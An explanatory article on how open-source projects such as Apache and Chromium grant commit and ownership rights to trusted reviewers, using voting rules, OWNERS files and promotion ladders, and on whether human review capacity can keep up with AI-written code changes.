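# How open-source projects promote trusted reviewers, and whether human review can keep pace with AI-written code

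## What a trusted reviewer is and why projects ration the role

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use and modify. Much of it, including the Linux kernel and the Chromium browser, grows through edits that strangers send in. Anyone can propose an edit, but only a limited group can accept it, and they decide after a review. In a review, someone other than the author reads the proposal, asks questions about it, and approves it or sends it back.

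Projects are slow to grant the right to decide which changes are merged, and they grant it to few people. Tan, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How to Gain Commit Rights in Modern Top Open Source Communities?*, examined the records of 734 popular projects on GitHub. They counted a developer as having gained the right when she first merged a change, according to the logs. In the median project, fewer than 2% of the developers who began without the right ever gained it. The rest include people who fixed a typo and left, so this figure is not a rejection rate.

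### The life of a change

Suppose a user of an open-source mapping library finds that it crashes on an empty file. She copies the project's code, edits four lines, adds a test and asks the project to accept the edit. Her proposed edit is a change, which GitHub calls a pull request, kernel developers call a patch, and Chromium developers call a change list, or CL. She is a contributor, someone who submits changes, reports or reviews without the right to approve or merge changes.

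On most projects, an automated service checks her change first. It builds the library with the new lines and runs the tests, a practice called continuous integration. For *Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development*, Gousios, Zaidman and colleagues surveyed 749 people who handled incoming changes on busy GitHub projects in 2014, and found that 75% of the projects already used continuous integration.

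Then people read the change. On GitHub anyone can join in, and half of the respondents to that survey said that people without direct access to the repository actively took part in reviews. One of them might point out that the new test covers only one of the library's two file formats. The contributor revises her change and uploads it again, perhaps several times.

Approval and merging come last. Merging a change means putting it into the project's main code, and only members of the core team can do that. A committer is someone the project has given the commit right, the permission to put changes into the main repository. A maintainer is responsible for all or part of the project and decides which changes go in. Often the same person is both a committer and a maintainer.

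A trusted reviewer is someone whose approval the project accepts as a reason to merge without repeating the whole review. The committer can glance at the summary of a four-line patch and merge it if a trusted reviewer has approved it, but still has to read the patch from scratch if only a stranger has. Most trusted reviewers are committers or maintainers, though in the Linux kernel a review can carry weight even if the reviewer has no power to merge.

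The contributor may never come back, and whoever stays has to maintain the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Pinto and colleagues that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects and wrote under 2% of the commits (a commit is one recorded set of edits).

Contributors who come back can climb a promotion ladder, a series of roles with increasing authority and tests between them. Some projects write their ladders down. OpenSSF's *Contributor Ladder*, for a security tool called Scorecard, starts with participants, who need only follow the code of conduct and the contribution guide. Members rank above them. The project can assign members work, and automated tests run on their changes without anyone having to start them.

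### Permission, competence and accountability

The word "trusted" combines three qualities that a reviewer can have separately: permission, competence and accountability. Permission means that the system counts her approval. Competence means that she would notice what is wrong with the change. Accountability means that when a bug report arrives eight months later, she will read it and either repair the damage or explain the decision.

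Only permission is a software setting. A project on GitHub can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges a change. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, only approvals from people with write or admin permission count towards that number. Other people's approvals appear on the page but have no effect on merging, and reviews by Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, don't affect it either. Repository owners and administrators can merge a change that nobody has approved.

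Splitting approval into parts can tie permission more closely to competence. Google describes three separate approvals in its account of its code review. Any other engineer can confirm that the code does what its author claims and that a colleague can understand it. An owner of the directory has to agree that the code belongs there. Someone who has passed the company's training in the programming language has to confirm that the code follows that language's good practices. One person often gives all three approvals.

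No setting can make a reviewer accountable. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) argues that review has long spread responsibility through a team, and that an automated reviewer can take over part of the judging but can't bear any of the responsibility.

An expert without commit rights can review code but can't approve it for merging. For example, the geographer who devised the map projection that our library implements might see that a change to the projection code will misplace everything near the poles. Nobody in the project knows more about this than she does, but a corrected version still couldn't be merged on her approval. She would have to convince a committer. The Apache Software Foundation, which houses several hundred open-source projects, treats releases in a similar way. Its *Becoming a committer* explains that anyone may test a release and vote on it, but only the votes of the project's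 management committee are binding. The foundation encourages outsiders to vote anyway, because they may find problems before users do. The geographer also hasn't promised the project anything, and she may be busy with another library by the time her correction turns out to be wrong.

A committer who reviews unfamiliar code has permission to approve it and is accountable for the result, but she may miss the mistake. Sensible committers pass such changes to someone else, as 42% of respondents to a survey by Gousios and colleagues said they did, but not everyone can. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises a 2016 study by Thongtanunam and colleagues, which found that many developers review modules they have never contributed to, and that the share of such reviewers is strongly related to the number of defects that surface in a module after release. We would expect this correlation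 if those reviewers let defects through, but it doesn't prove that they do, since a neglected module might attract both unfamiliar reviewers and bugs.

The most awkward case is the former expert who still has write permission, because nothing looks wrong. He wrote the file-reading code five years ago, then changed jobs and kept his access. Now he approves a change as a favour to an old colleague. GitHub checks his permission level, so his approval counts. But other people have since rewritten the code he knew, and he won't be around when it breaks. Anyone who steals his password can also approve changes. Requiring reviewers to stay active partly addresses the problem, and OpenSSF expects this of the members on its ladder.

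Projects use promotion to try to give permission only to people who are competent and accountable. An administrator can grant permission in a minute, but she has to infer competence and accountability from what a person does, and that evidence takes time to accumulate.

This also explains why projects ration the role. According to the Apache Software Foundation, a project makes someone a committer because it expects to benefit, not as a reward or recognition. Each new committer adds hours of review but is also one more person who can let bad code in. Refusing a good candidate is the less harmful mistake, because the project loses some help but can ask her again next year. If it promotes a bad one, it may find out only after its users do, and then it has to revoke a volunteer's commit access, which is unpleasant for everyone.

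### What a reviewer does besides finding bugs

Much of code review is not about finding bugs, so a reviewer needs more than programming skill. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that at Microsoft only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned long-term maintainability. Google likewise says that correctness is not the main benefit it gets from review. Its directory owners ask whether the code will be hard to maintain, whether it adds to the work the team has put off, and whether the team has the expertise to look after it.

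A reviewer first has to decide whether the project wants the change at all. Suppose our contributor also adds a working option that makes the library skip damaged files. A maintainer may still refuse it because another module already does this under a different name, because the project plans to drop that file format, or because users would rely on the option and somebody would have to maintain it for years. Gousios and colleagues found that fit with the project's goals and technical design came right after code quality among the reasons for accepting a change. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) analysed the questions reviewers ask while they work and found that, whatever the details of the code, they asked about a change's rationale, risks and compatibility with future plans.

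The answers often lie outside the edited lines. In one of Farrag's examples, an AI agent had changed some documentation, and the reviewer replied that people more commonly use another function, which was defined in a file the agent had not touched. Among 92,042 review comments on changes by AI agents, 6.5% named an existing item outside the change, and the odds of this rose by about a third for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Human-written changes showed a similar pattern. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's automatic method misses many such references.

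*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) supports the older view. It calls finding defects the central purpose of review and cites a Microsoft survey in which 165 managers and 873 programmers ranked it first among their motives. That survey covers what people want from review, while Czerwonka and colleagues' percentages describe what reviewers write, so the two are compatible. Counting comments also doesn't measure their value, since one comment that stops a security hole may be worth more than a hundred about naming. Even so, a reviewer can't tell whether the project wants the feature by reading the edited lines more closely.

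### Why effort used to count as evidence

For most of the history of open source, reviewers could infer something about a change's author before reading it closely. To fix the empty-file crash, a stranger had to find the right file in a large codebase, get the library to build, learn the project's conventions and write the lines, which might take a weekend. People who didn't care about a mapping library were unlikely to spend a weekend on it, so a tidy, working change suggested that its author understood the code and might answer questions about it. Economists call this a costly signal. It is informative because people who lack the quality it indicates would rarely find it worth the effort.

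Maintainers read changes in this way. One respondent told Gousios and colleagues that people who describe their change clearly "have usually put more time and thought into their submission". The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto makes a broader claim in the README for Vouch, his system for recording which contributors a project trusts (Ecosyste.ms hosts a copy). He writes that the work of understanding a codebase, making a change and submitting it used to be enough to keep out many poor contributions from unqualified people. That work never kept out all of them, and even in 2014 respondents to the Gousios survey struggled to keep up quality and to decide which changes to read first. Large projects could have more than 100 changes open at a time.

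AI systems have weakened the signal by removing most of the effort behind it. Cabunoc Mayes, who works with open-source maintainers at GitHub, wrote in 2026 that clean code, a fast turnaround and a grasp of complexity once showed that someone had invested time in the codebase. AI can now produce all of them in seconds, while a review takes as much work as before. Rahman and colleagues, who surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, describe the older arrangement as an implicit contract in which contributors make their changes reviewable and reviewers give scarce attention in return. Their respondents did not reject AI-written changes outright, but they wanted a stated rationale, a limited scope, checks beyond the automated tests, a person who replies, and someone who will own the code after the merge. In effect, they were asking directly for things that effort used to imply, though their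 stated preferences may not match their behaviour.

### Why a project has to make its own reviewers

Even engineers who have passed a company's hiring process need experience with a particular part of the code to review it well, so hiring does not immediately fix a shortage of reviewers. When Microsoft engineers reviewed a part of the code that was new to them, the code's authors found only 33% of their comments useful, according to Czerwonka and colleagues. The share rose to about 67% by the third review of the same part and reached the project's long-term average by the fourth. Bosu, Greiler and Bird, in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, analysed 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects and also found that a reviewer's share of useful comments rises steeply during the first year.

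Turzo and Bosu, however, found no significant link between the usefulness of a review and the reviewer's previous experience writing or reviewing the same files, although general coding experience did help. So some of the skill carries over to unfamiliar files, and familiarity may matter less than the Microsoft numbers suggest. All three studies are also based on the comments reviewers made, so they provide little evidence about the bugs reviewers missed.

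The stronger reason for developing reviewers inside the project is that they need knowledge of the team and a track record, which these studies don't measure. Tan and colleagues read the promotion policies of 43 projects, and one of them requires committers to have "a good sense of the will and expectations of the project team". People learn this by watching the team accept some changes and refuse others, not from a previous job. They also need time in the project to show they are accountable, since a newcomer has had no chance to break something and then come back to fix it.

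Employers can still help. Some of the policies favour people from companies with a record of contributing, as at Flutter, a toolkit for building apps. Tan and colleagues also estimate that committers make up about 30% of all developers in these communities, far more than the 2% promotion rate would produce. Imperfect logs may account for some of the gap, but many committers probably had commit rights from their first recorded change, as founders or staff. A company can thus give a new employee commit rights on her first day, but she has to acquire the other qualities of a trusted reviewer herself, in working hours the company can pay for.

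### Review capacity

Review capacity is the number of changes that a project's trusted reviewers can properly review in a given period:

**review capacity = reviewers × hours each gives to review ÷ hours per change**

Czerwonka and colleagues cite an average of six hours of reviewing a week. Bacchelli (2022) quotes a 2019 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which about 70% of developers spent between two and eight hours. Many of these people review as part of a paid job, so a volunteer may well manage less. In an example by Cabunoc Mayes, a maintainer spends 45 minutes on a first careful reply. If each change takes that long, ten reviewers working six hours a week can handle 80 changes a week. They can handle about 27 at two hours each and about 107 at eight.

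The hours per change have to include everybody's time. If the project wants two people to review each change, as some in the Gousios survey did, the 80 falls to 40. It also falls to 40 if changes arrive without explanations and the reviewer needs another 45 minutes to work out what each one is for. Changes that the project rejects use up hours too.

The formula is also optimistic, because it treats reviewers as interchangeable. When the only person who understands the projection code is on holiday, other reviewers' spare hours don't help much. Respondents to the Gousios survey named reviewer availability more often than any other factor as strongly affecting how long a decision takes.

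When changes arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, either the queue grows or the reviews get worse. A project can ask its reviewers for more hours, try to cut the time each change needs, or promote more reviewers. Promotion takes up review time at first, because current reviewers must read the candidates' work and comment on it. For any project that receives many AI-written changes, it therefore matters how long it takes someone to become a trusted reviewer and whether human review can keep pace with what AI systems produce.

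## Apache: commit rights granted by vote for sustained work

The Apache Software Foundation is a US non-profit whose projects include a widely used web server and Log4j, a library that programs use to keep logs. Each established project has a Project Management Committee (PMC), which decides what to release and whom to promote. According to the foundation's overview *PMCs*, every committee must follow common rules on matters such as licensing, but the board gives no technical direction and each committee sets its own standards for promotion.

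Most projects nevertheless use much the same promotion ladder, which the foundation describes in its *ASF Contributor Ladder*.

| Role | Who decides | On what evidence | What the person can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Nobody | None | Use the software, ask questions and make suggestions |
| Contributor | Nobody; a person becomes one by contributing | A bug report, an answer to another user, an edit to the code or documentation | Join discussions and cast non-binding votes |
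| Committer | The project's PMC | Contributions to the project and conduct towards others in it | Put changes into the main repository |
| PMC member | The existing PMC | Sustained work across the project, including reviews and tests of releases | Cast binding votes on releases, new committers and new PMC members |
| Foundation member | The existing foundation members | Work that helps the foundation as a whole | Elect the board and nominate further members |

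Committers can change a project's main code, but only members of its project management committee can cast binding votes to release it. This is because an Apache release is legally an act of the foundation, which bears any liability for it in place of the individual developers, and the committee is responsible for oversight. A release needs at least three votes in favour from committee members, so each committee needs at least three active members.

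Foundation members resemble shareholders in a company. They elect the nine directors each year, but membership doesn't give them commit rights in projects where they have done no work.

### How a committee elects a committer

Suppose the mapping library is an Apache project, and the contributor who fixed the empty-file crash has gone on to fix other bugs, answer users' questions and rewrite a confusing page of documentation. Before she can become a committer, someone on the PMC has to notice her. *Welcome to the Larger ASF Family*, the foundation's letter to new PMC members, reminds them to look out for potential committers and mentor them. The foundation's board wrote to existing members that planning for their own succession might be their most important responsibility.

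A member of the project management committee (PMC) who wants to promote a contributor writes to the committee's private mailing list and gives reasons. In a sample nomination from Apache Arrow, a project for handling data in memory, the candidate has been active for six months, fixing bugs and making the software work better with other implementations. The discussion is private so that members can be frank, but a candidate who later joins the PMC can read it.

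Members can search the mailing lists and the bug tracker to see what a candidate has contributed and how she treats people. The foundation's guide to electing committers suggests looking at how she responds to criticism, whether she persists with difficult problems and whether she helps with dull tasks. It also advises against waiting too long, because a good candidate may become disillusioned.

If the discussion goes well, a member calls a vote, which normally stays open for a week. The candidate needs at least three votes in favour and no vetoes. A member who vetoes her has to give reasons and be prepared to defend them, and the others can try to change that member's mind. On a committee of three, every member has to vote for her, so she can fail because one of them is away. These are the foundation's standard rules, but a committee may follow its own documented procedure.

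After a successful vote, the PMC invites the contributor privately, which lets her decline without embarrassment. The standard invitation doesn't oblige her to do more work than before. If she accepts, she signs a contributor licence agreement covering the work she gives to the foundation. Once the foundation's secretary has filed it, the secretary or the PMC's chair requests an account for her, which the infrastructure team may take a few days to create. The chair makes sure she can write to the repository, and a PMC member announces her election on the public list.

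### Joining the PMC

Some projects elect every new committer to the PMC in the same vote. In others, committers work for months or years before the PMC considers them for membership. The threshold is again three votes in favour and no vetoes. *Inviting a New PMC member*, a foundation guide for projects that hold a separate election, recommends a week of voting. The foundation's advice to committers gives 72 hours as the minimum.

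A new PMC member no longer has to wait for the board, although some of Apache's own pages still describe a waiting period. A 2013 rule required at least 72 hours' notice to the board, and any director could delay an appointment by objecting in writing. The directors replaced that rule in September 2022. The new rule, recorded in the board minutes on the *PMC Membership Change Process*, requires notice only to the committee's private list, and the appointment takes effect when somebody updates the foundation's records. According to the foundation's *Project Management Committee Guide*, the project can make that update as soon as the candidate accepts, and an automatic email then informs the board. Apache's advice to committers still gives the board 72 hours to object, but the 2022 resolution expressly replaced all earlier procedures, so it should prevail.

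Removing a PMC member is harder. To remove someone against her will, a committee has to ask the board, which looks for signs of disagreement in the project and typically decides at its next monthly meeting. Because a committee can appoint members on its own but needs the board to force them out, it has another reason to elect them carefully.

### Whose merit it is, and how long it lasts

Apache calls the standing a person earns through contributions "merit", and it belongs to the individual. Project management committees vote on a named person rather than a GitHub account, and the foundation expects committee members to act for the project, not for their employers. If a committer changes jobs, she keeps her commit rights, and her old employer can't transfer them to her replacement.

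Merit also counts only in the project where it was earned. A committer on Apache's web server who wants commit rights in the mapping library has to earn them there, even if people on the library's PMC know her reputation. Her agreement and account carry over, so she would have little paperwork to do after a successful vote.

Merit doesn't normally expire. Under the foundation's guide for committers on new projects, inactive committers face no penalty and can pick up where they left off if they return. Established projects can make their own rules and may retire committers who never contribute, but the foundation sees no problem with keeping inactive PMC members.

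Letting inactive committers keep their commit rights suits volunteers, whose free time comes and goes. A committer who stops for two years to look after a child doesn't have to earn those rights again. But the same rule lets former experts approve changes to code they no longer know. The board sometimes holds a roll call, in which at least three PMC members have to reply that they are still paying attention. This shows whether anyone is overseeing the project, but it doesn't test whether each committer still understands the code.

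### Review before the commit or after it

Projects also differ in what a committer may do alone. Under review-then-commit, other committers must approve a change before it goes into the main code. Under commit-then-review, a committer adds the change first and other committers review it afterwards. A project can combine the two, such as by letting committers edit documentation freely while requiring approval for code.

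The foundation's voting rules allow a committer to announce a patch and commit it if nobody objects within a set period, such as three days. Apache calls this lazy consensus. Projects that review code before committing it cannot use lazy consensus for code, so their reviewers have to spend time on every code change. A commit-then-review project can keep committing code when its reviewers are busy, at the risk that nobody reads the change. Anyone who vetoes a code change has to give a technical reason, such as a security hole or a loss of speed, or the veto has no effect.

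Apache TomEE, which makes a server for Java applications, departs further from the usual pattern. In its *Management and Voting*, the project describes PMC membership as a legal service to the project and asks people to say "thank you" to a new member instead of "congratulations". It plays down the difference between committers and everyone else, makes its decisions on the public developer list, and votes on people in public. Because a public "no" can hurt, it asks the proposer to collect feedback beforehand and anyone with doubts to help the candidate improve. Candidates therefore learn what they are missing, which they may not if a committee discusses them in private.

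### The dispute over merit

The foundation doesn't promise promotion. Its advice to would-be committers includes the warning that "You can do everything listed here for years, and still not become a committer." PMC members decide for their own reasons. Committers can't nominate themselves for the PMC, and the standard election procedure has no step for telling unsuccessful candidates the result. Contributors can gauge their chances from the project's past reports to the board, which indicate how often it promotes people and how long others took.

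Apache describes its system as a meritocracy, in which people earn greater influence through "sustained, constructive contribution", according to the foundation's guide to consensus. One objection is that this rewards free time, visibility and an employer's support as well as ability. The foundation's own advice supports this objection. The foundation tells contributors to set aside time every week, and preferably every day, to follow the project's discussions. It also recommends getting to know the important people on the project and giving talks at conferences. A committee can judge only the work it sees, so someone whose employer pays her to work on the project and sends her to conferences can show it far more than an equally able person with two free hours on a Sunday.

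Under Apache's guidance, design, documentation, testing and organising events all count towards promotion, so a candidate doesn't have to produce a large amount of code. The foundation wants contributors to work on things that benefit all users, not only their employers, and warns that people who talk just to be seen fool nobody. Projects have to make decisions on their mailing lists, typically leaving at least 72 hours for replies, which helps people who can't attend a meeting or who live in another time zone. The foundation also gave 19 people travel grants totalling $54,000 in its 2026 fiscal year.

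These measures recognise more kinds of work and make contributors easier to notice, but writing documentation also takes free time. A stronger reply starts from the foundation's view that promotion should serve the project. If the project needs committers who will answer a bug report eight months later, the time a candidate has already given is useful evidence of whether she will.

That reply is more convincing about accountability than about competence. Apache sets no minimum hours for committers and, according to its guide for new projects, welcomes even small, steady contributions. A committee that expects daily activity from candidates therefore asks for more than the role requires, and it may overlook a good reviewer who could give the project two hours a week. It is hard to tell from the rules alone how often this happens. To find out, one would have to compare contributors who did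 similar work but differed in free time or employer, and see whom the committees elected.

### What the voters know about a candidate's reviewing

A new committer can merge other people's changes, so in most projects the vote makes her a trusted reviewer. The voters may have much better evidence of how she writes code than of how she reviews it. The foundation's guide groups its criteria under cooperation, mentoring, community, commitment and skill. Under skill, it lists a general understanding of the project, the quality of the candidate's discussion by email, and whether her patches are easy to apply after "only a cursory review".

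If committers have merged 20 of a contributor's changes with hardly a comment, they know that she writes careful code, but not whether she would notice a mistake in a stranger's change, particularly one that looks tidy.

The foundation encourages contributors to review changes before they have any authority, but mainly to clear old changes and show users that the project is active. Willingness to review and discuss other people's changes is more clearly among the qualities that committees look for in PMC members. In a project that elects committers and PMC members separately, the foundation's guidance therefore emphasizes reviewing more after a person has already gained the right to merge.

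The conduct criteria are relevant to reviewing. Reviewers have to explain their decisions to authors, so it helps if they take criticism well and write clearly. A long public record of helping users is also good evidence of accountability, which a bug-finding test would not provide.

The missing evidence about a candidate's reviewing matters more when a project reviews code before it is committed. Under commit-then-review, a new committer can add her own code before anyone else reviews it, so her record as an author is highly relevant. Under review-then-commit, the project relies on her to judge other people's code, which the voters may never have seen her do. A committee can address this by reading her comments on other people's changes before it votes, and the foundation allows it to add this as a criterion.

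Apache usually gives a committer access to a whole project, including code she may not know well enough to judge, and relies on her to leave that code to others. As Apache writes in its standard invitation, "We like to work on trust rather than unnecessary constraints."

### How fast the number of committers grows

Apache had 9,905 committers across 295 projects in fiscal year 2025 (*FY2025 Annual Report*, 2025) and 10,225 across 302 projects in fiscal year 2026 (*FY2026 Annual Report*, 2026), an increase of 3.2% in committers.

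The headline figures in these reports don't include the number of people elected each year, and the increase of 320 committers is only a rough substitute. Departures probably reduce that figure only a little, because inactive committers can usually keep their status. The figure also excludes existing Apache committers elected by another project. By this measure, Apache gains about one new committer per project per year.

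Growth was somewhat faster over a longer period. In 2021 the foundation's announcement of its annual report listed more than 8,200 committers, which implies growth of about 4.5% a year up to 2026. At that rate the number would double in about 16 years, compared with about 22 at the latest rate. The figure for 2024 is less reliable. That September the Apache Software Foundation (2024) reported 8,400 committers, but it was probably repeating an old number, since otherwise it would have gained 200 committers in three years and then 1,505 in one.

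Many of these people are not active. Tech Monitor reported that 3,280 of more than 7,000 committers changed code in the 2019 fiscal year. That count may leave out people who only reviewed, and it includes people who committed their own work and reviewed nothing. The total number of committers is therefore a poor guide to Apache's review capacity.

Some of the work that reaches these projects has grown much faster than the number of committers. The foundation's security team handled 650 reports of possible vulnerabilities in the 2025 fiscal year and received 1,862 in 2026. The foundation says a significant number of the reports since January 2026 have come from people who used AI to find the problem or write the report. These reports are not code changes, but somebody who knows the code still has to read them to find out whether the problems are real. The foundation expects to need some months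 to learn how many are.

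## Chromium: approval rights tied to directories

An Apache committer can usually change any part of her project, and the foundation relies on her to leave unfamiliar code to others. Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds its Chrome browser, relies less on such restraint because it splits approval into two grants. Committer status covers the whole project and lets a person review changes and submit them for merging. Ownership covers a single directory (a folder of related code) and everything inside it, and a change to that directory normally needs an owner's approval.

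### Becoming a committer

Chromium's *Become a Committer* requires three existing committers to vouch for a candidate, and at least one of them must own some part of the code. The rules set no minimum number of changes. One committer emails the others with the candidate's name, the reasons for promoting her and a list of representative merged changes, if she has any. Two more committers second the nomination. The candidate sets up a security key for her account, and the process usually takes less than two weeks. Chromium bars anyone on a restricted-party list, such as the US government's Entity List, and employees of companies on those lists.

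Chromium dropped its minimum number of changes for new committers in September 2026, so candidates no longer need any qualifying changes. The project's guidance doesn't explain why. Chromium previously asked for 10 to 20 non-trivial changes, with reviews from at least three different people, and gave committers five working days to object to a nomination. In April 2026, *Committer Requirements regarding AI code* (Ravichandran, 2026) added that candidates could use AI tools, but that the changes they relied on to qualify had to show their own ability to produce good code. A sister project, Chrome DevTools, makes the browser's tools for web developers and has its own rule. Its *What is a committer?* asks for 20 non-trivial changes, with reviews from at least three different committers.

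Committers now vouch for a candidate's security credentials and intentions. If the candidate works for an organisation that already contributes to Chromium, a colleague can do this without vouching for the quality of the candidate's work or knowledge of the project's procedures. Other candidates need committers who know them well enough to trust their intentions, often from meeting them at a conference or on several video calls. Whoever vouches for a candidate is also responsible for mentoring them on the community's standards.

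Committer status has therefore become weaker evidence of competence. A new committer may never have written a change for Chromium, yet her approval counts in a review. Chromium relies mainly on ownership to check competence, but it also tells committers to approve only what they are qualified to review, and can revoke the status of those who don't comply.

### Reading an OWNERS file

An OWNERS file is a text file that lists the people who may approve changes to the directory it is in. Chromium's developers review code in a program called Gerrit, which reads these files and blocks a change from merging until the right owners have approved it.

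Owners of a directory also own its subdirectories, unless a file further down stops this. Suppose Chromium had a map viewer in the directory `chrome/browser/maps`. Anyone named in the OWNERS file for `chrome/browser` could approve changes to it, and so could the people named in the map viewer's own file:

```
# Owners of the map viewer
ana@example.com
ben@example.com  # Only for the tile cache.
per-file README.md=*
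per-file *.mojom=set noparent
per-file *.mojom=file://ipc/SECURITY_OWNERS
```

1. The first line is a comment for human readers, which Gerrit ignores.
2. Ana can approve changes to the files in this directory and its subdirectories, except where a later line removes that right.
3. Ben has the same rights as Ana. The comment asks people to send him only changes to the tile cache, but Gerrit's *find-owners Backend* confirms that the software doesn't interpret comments, so his approval counts for the other files too.
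4. A `per-file` rule applies only to files whose names match it. The asterisk after the equals sign makes every committer an owner of the README file, so no specialist has to approve a corrected spelling.
5. The fifth line covers all files whose names end in `.mojom`, which define messages between parts of the browser. For these files, `set noparent` removes the rights of Ana, Ben and the owners of every directory above.
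6. The last line gives those rights to the people named in another file, a list of security reviewers.

The last two lines belong together, because if somebody deleted the sixth and kept the fifth, nobody could approve a change to the message files. Chromium's real directory for client hints, a browser feature, has an OWNERS file much like the invented one, with three names followed by the same two lines.

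A `set noparent` line without `per-file` cuts off inheritance for the whole directory. According to Chromium's *Code Reviews*, teams should rarely do this, and they must consult the project's top-level technical owners first, except for message files. Inherited owners can approve a change when the local owners are away, and `set noparent` removes that backup in return for specialist review.

### Whose approval a change needs

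Suppose the contributor from the mapping library now writes a Chromium change that lets users save a place on the map as a bookmark. She isn't a Chromium committer. She edits an ordinary file in `chrome/browser/bookmarks` and a message file, `places.mojom`, in `chrome/browser/maps`.

The second directory is security-sensitive because of the message file. Chrome isolates untrusted web content in separate processes, which are running programs with limited access to one another. A badly designed message between processes could let a malicious website bypass that isolation.

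The author's change needs approval from an owner of the bookmarks directory and from a security reviewer. Ana owns the map viewer, but she can't approve the message file. Because the author isn't a committer, the change also needs approval from two committers. Owners must be committers, so the two owners' approvals meet this requirement too if they come from different people. If one person holds both roles, another committer has to approve the change as well.

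The requirement falls as the author gains authority:

| The author's status | Approvals the change needs |
|---|---|
| Not a committer | A bookmarks owner and a security reviewer, with at least two committers approving in total |
| Committer, but not an owner of either directory | A bookmarks owner and a security reviewer, who may be the same person |
| Committer and owner of the bookmarks directory | A security reviewer |

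In the last case, Gerrit treats the author as having approved her own bookmarks file, and the security reviewer serves as the second committer. If she also edited an ordinary file in the map viewer, she would need approval from Ana, Ben or an owner of a higher directory. One owner of `chrome/browser` could approve both ordinary files, but not the message file.

The security reviewer may know nothing about maps or bookmarks, so Chromium's *IPC Reviews* guide asks authors to explain where the data comes from, which processes it passes between and what privileges those processes have. Authors can send a review request to the security team's shared address, and an automated system assigns a random reviewer within about five minutes, to spread the work and the knowledge.

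Non-committers can also lose existing approvals when they upload a new version of a change, even if the edit is trivial. In *Gerrit drops +1 votes for trivial change* (2025), Shiyi, a contributor at Intel, asked whether this was intentional. Dirk Pranke, who had written much of Chromium's ownership software, replied that it largely was, because even a one-line edit can break something or be malicious. He suggested becoming a committer. Committers who upload a new version keep the approvals for files they haven't altered since the previous version.

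### What changed on 24 March 2021

Before 24 March 2021, committers could avoid both kinds of review. They could approve their own changes, and they could bypass the OWNERS rule because it was enforced only by a presubmit check, a script that runs before a change goes in. Gerrit has blocked both workarounds since that date. Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS* notes that outside contributors had rarely used them, while their use was more common within Google. The change therefore mainly restricted people the project already trusted.

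Chromium saves time by letting a bot called Rubber Stamper replace the human reviewer when software can verify that a change is safe, for example when it cleanly reverses an earlier one. The bot never gives an owner's approval, because one person could then silently undo a security fix. Documentation still needs human review, because a majority of senior leaders thought the better quality was worth the lost time. A few people can bypass Gerrit in an emergency.

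Apart from these exceptions, at least two committers now take part in every change, as author or reviewers. Chromium applies the same rule to AI-written changes. A committer who submits one counts as one of the two human reviewers, so she has to read and understand it before asking anyone else to review it, and she can lose her committer status if she doesn't.

### How a committer becomes an owner

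To become an owner, a candidate must have been a committer for at least three months. Chromium also expects candidates to have made a substantial number of non-trivial changes to the directory, to have written or reviewed substantial work there in the last 90 days, and to already give high-quality reviews. The existing owners add new ones by consensus. In directories that seldom change, they can make exceptions to the requirements for substantial and recent work.

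The minimum wait to become an owner used to be six months. In *Restriction to become OWNER in Chromium project*, Honda (2018) objected that candidates can't shorten the wait by working harder, and that it doesn't measure ability. Others in the discussion agreed that people learn different parts of the code at different speeds and that existing owners should decide. One participant had joined two OWNERS files in under five months, since no software enforced the limit. Another suggested requiring several years for the most important directories, but Peter Kasting replied that the owners there could be trusted to choose well. The group settled on three months as a recommendation, but the current policy words it as a requirement.

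Chromium's *Expectations for chrome/browser/web_applications/OWNERS* describes how a committer can show that she is able to review code for the web applications team, which handles websites that users install like ordinary programs. She first has to know the team's architecture and tests, and when to send a question to a specialist. She then asks an owner for shadow reviews. Over a week or so, the owner sends her a few real changes, and she reviews each one before the owner does. The owner then adds comments to the review, writes to her privately or talks to her in person. The team finds that talking often works better because she can ask questions.

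Suppose the candidate checks a change line by line and approves it, but misses that it adds a new database. One of the team's sample comments covers this case: the feature already stores the same information in too many places, and moving data out of a badly chosen one later would be risky and take a lot of work. The owner can explain this and then watch whether she raises similar questions about the next change. Candidates usually need more than one shadow review. When the owner is satisfied, he submits a change that adds her name to the OWNERS file and explains why she deserves it.

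This procedure provides evidence that an Apache committee may lack when it elects a committer. The owner sees which mistakes the candidate notices in other people's code and can compare her comments with his own. He would have had to review those changes anyway, so the extra work is mostly explaining. A few reviews are still a small sample, and a candidate may be unusually careful when she knows an owner will check her work. They also don't show whether she will answer a bug report eight months later, for which her earlier work in the directory is better evidence.

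Chromium's security reviewers have used a similar test. Under older guidance, new recruits describe their security experience and then do about three reviews, which an existing reviewer also checks. Other teams have their own procedures, and the project-wide policy doesn't require shadowing.

Owners can also lose their status if they stop doing the work. A script regularly removes owners who have contributed nothing for several quarters. A fellow owner can propose removing an active owner who has failed to meet the expectations for more than a quarter, after giving him four weeks' notice. If he doesn't agree, the proposal needs three approvals and no objections after five working days. Committers may lose their status after a year without activity in Gerrit, though the project normally restores it on request. These rules reduce the risk of a former expert approving changes to code he no longer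 knows, but they create some paperwork for people who return from a long leave.

### Small directories and wide changes

Narrow ownership lets a person qualify as a reviewer once she knows one part of the code. *Why Chromium has code owners* (2015), a Chromium developer's blog post on meowni.ca, puts the project at 7 million lines of code and about 2,000 committers. If reviewers had needed to know the whole browser, hardly anyone would have qualified. Chromium prefers many directories, each with a few specific owners, to large directories with many owners.

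But dividing the code this finely leaves some directories dependent on one or two people. Honda thought Chromium was generally short of owners. In the same discussion, Alexandre Courbot described a case in which a directory's only owner leaves, or suddenly receives more changes than he can review, and nobody else has been a committer long enough to become an owner. Nico Weber replied that every OWNERS file should name at least two people.

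Owners of higher directories can step in, but they may know the code less well. Chromium also discourages authors from sending changes to top-level owners because those owners are likely to be overloaded. The 2015 post mentions an owner of the Windows interface code who did more than 500 reviews a quarter, or about 38 a week. At 45 minutes each, that would be 29 hours of reviewing a week, and he also wrote code. He must have reviewed many changes much faster, or worked very long hours.

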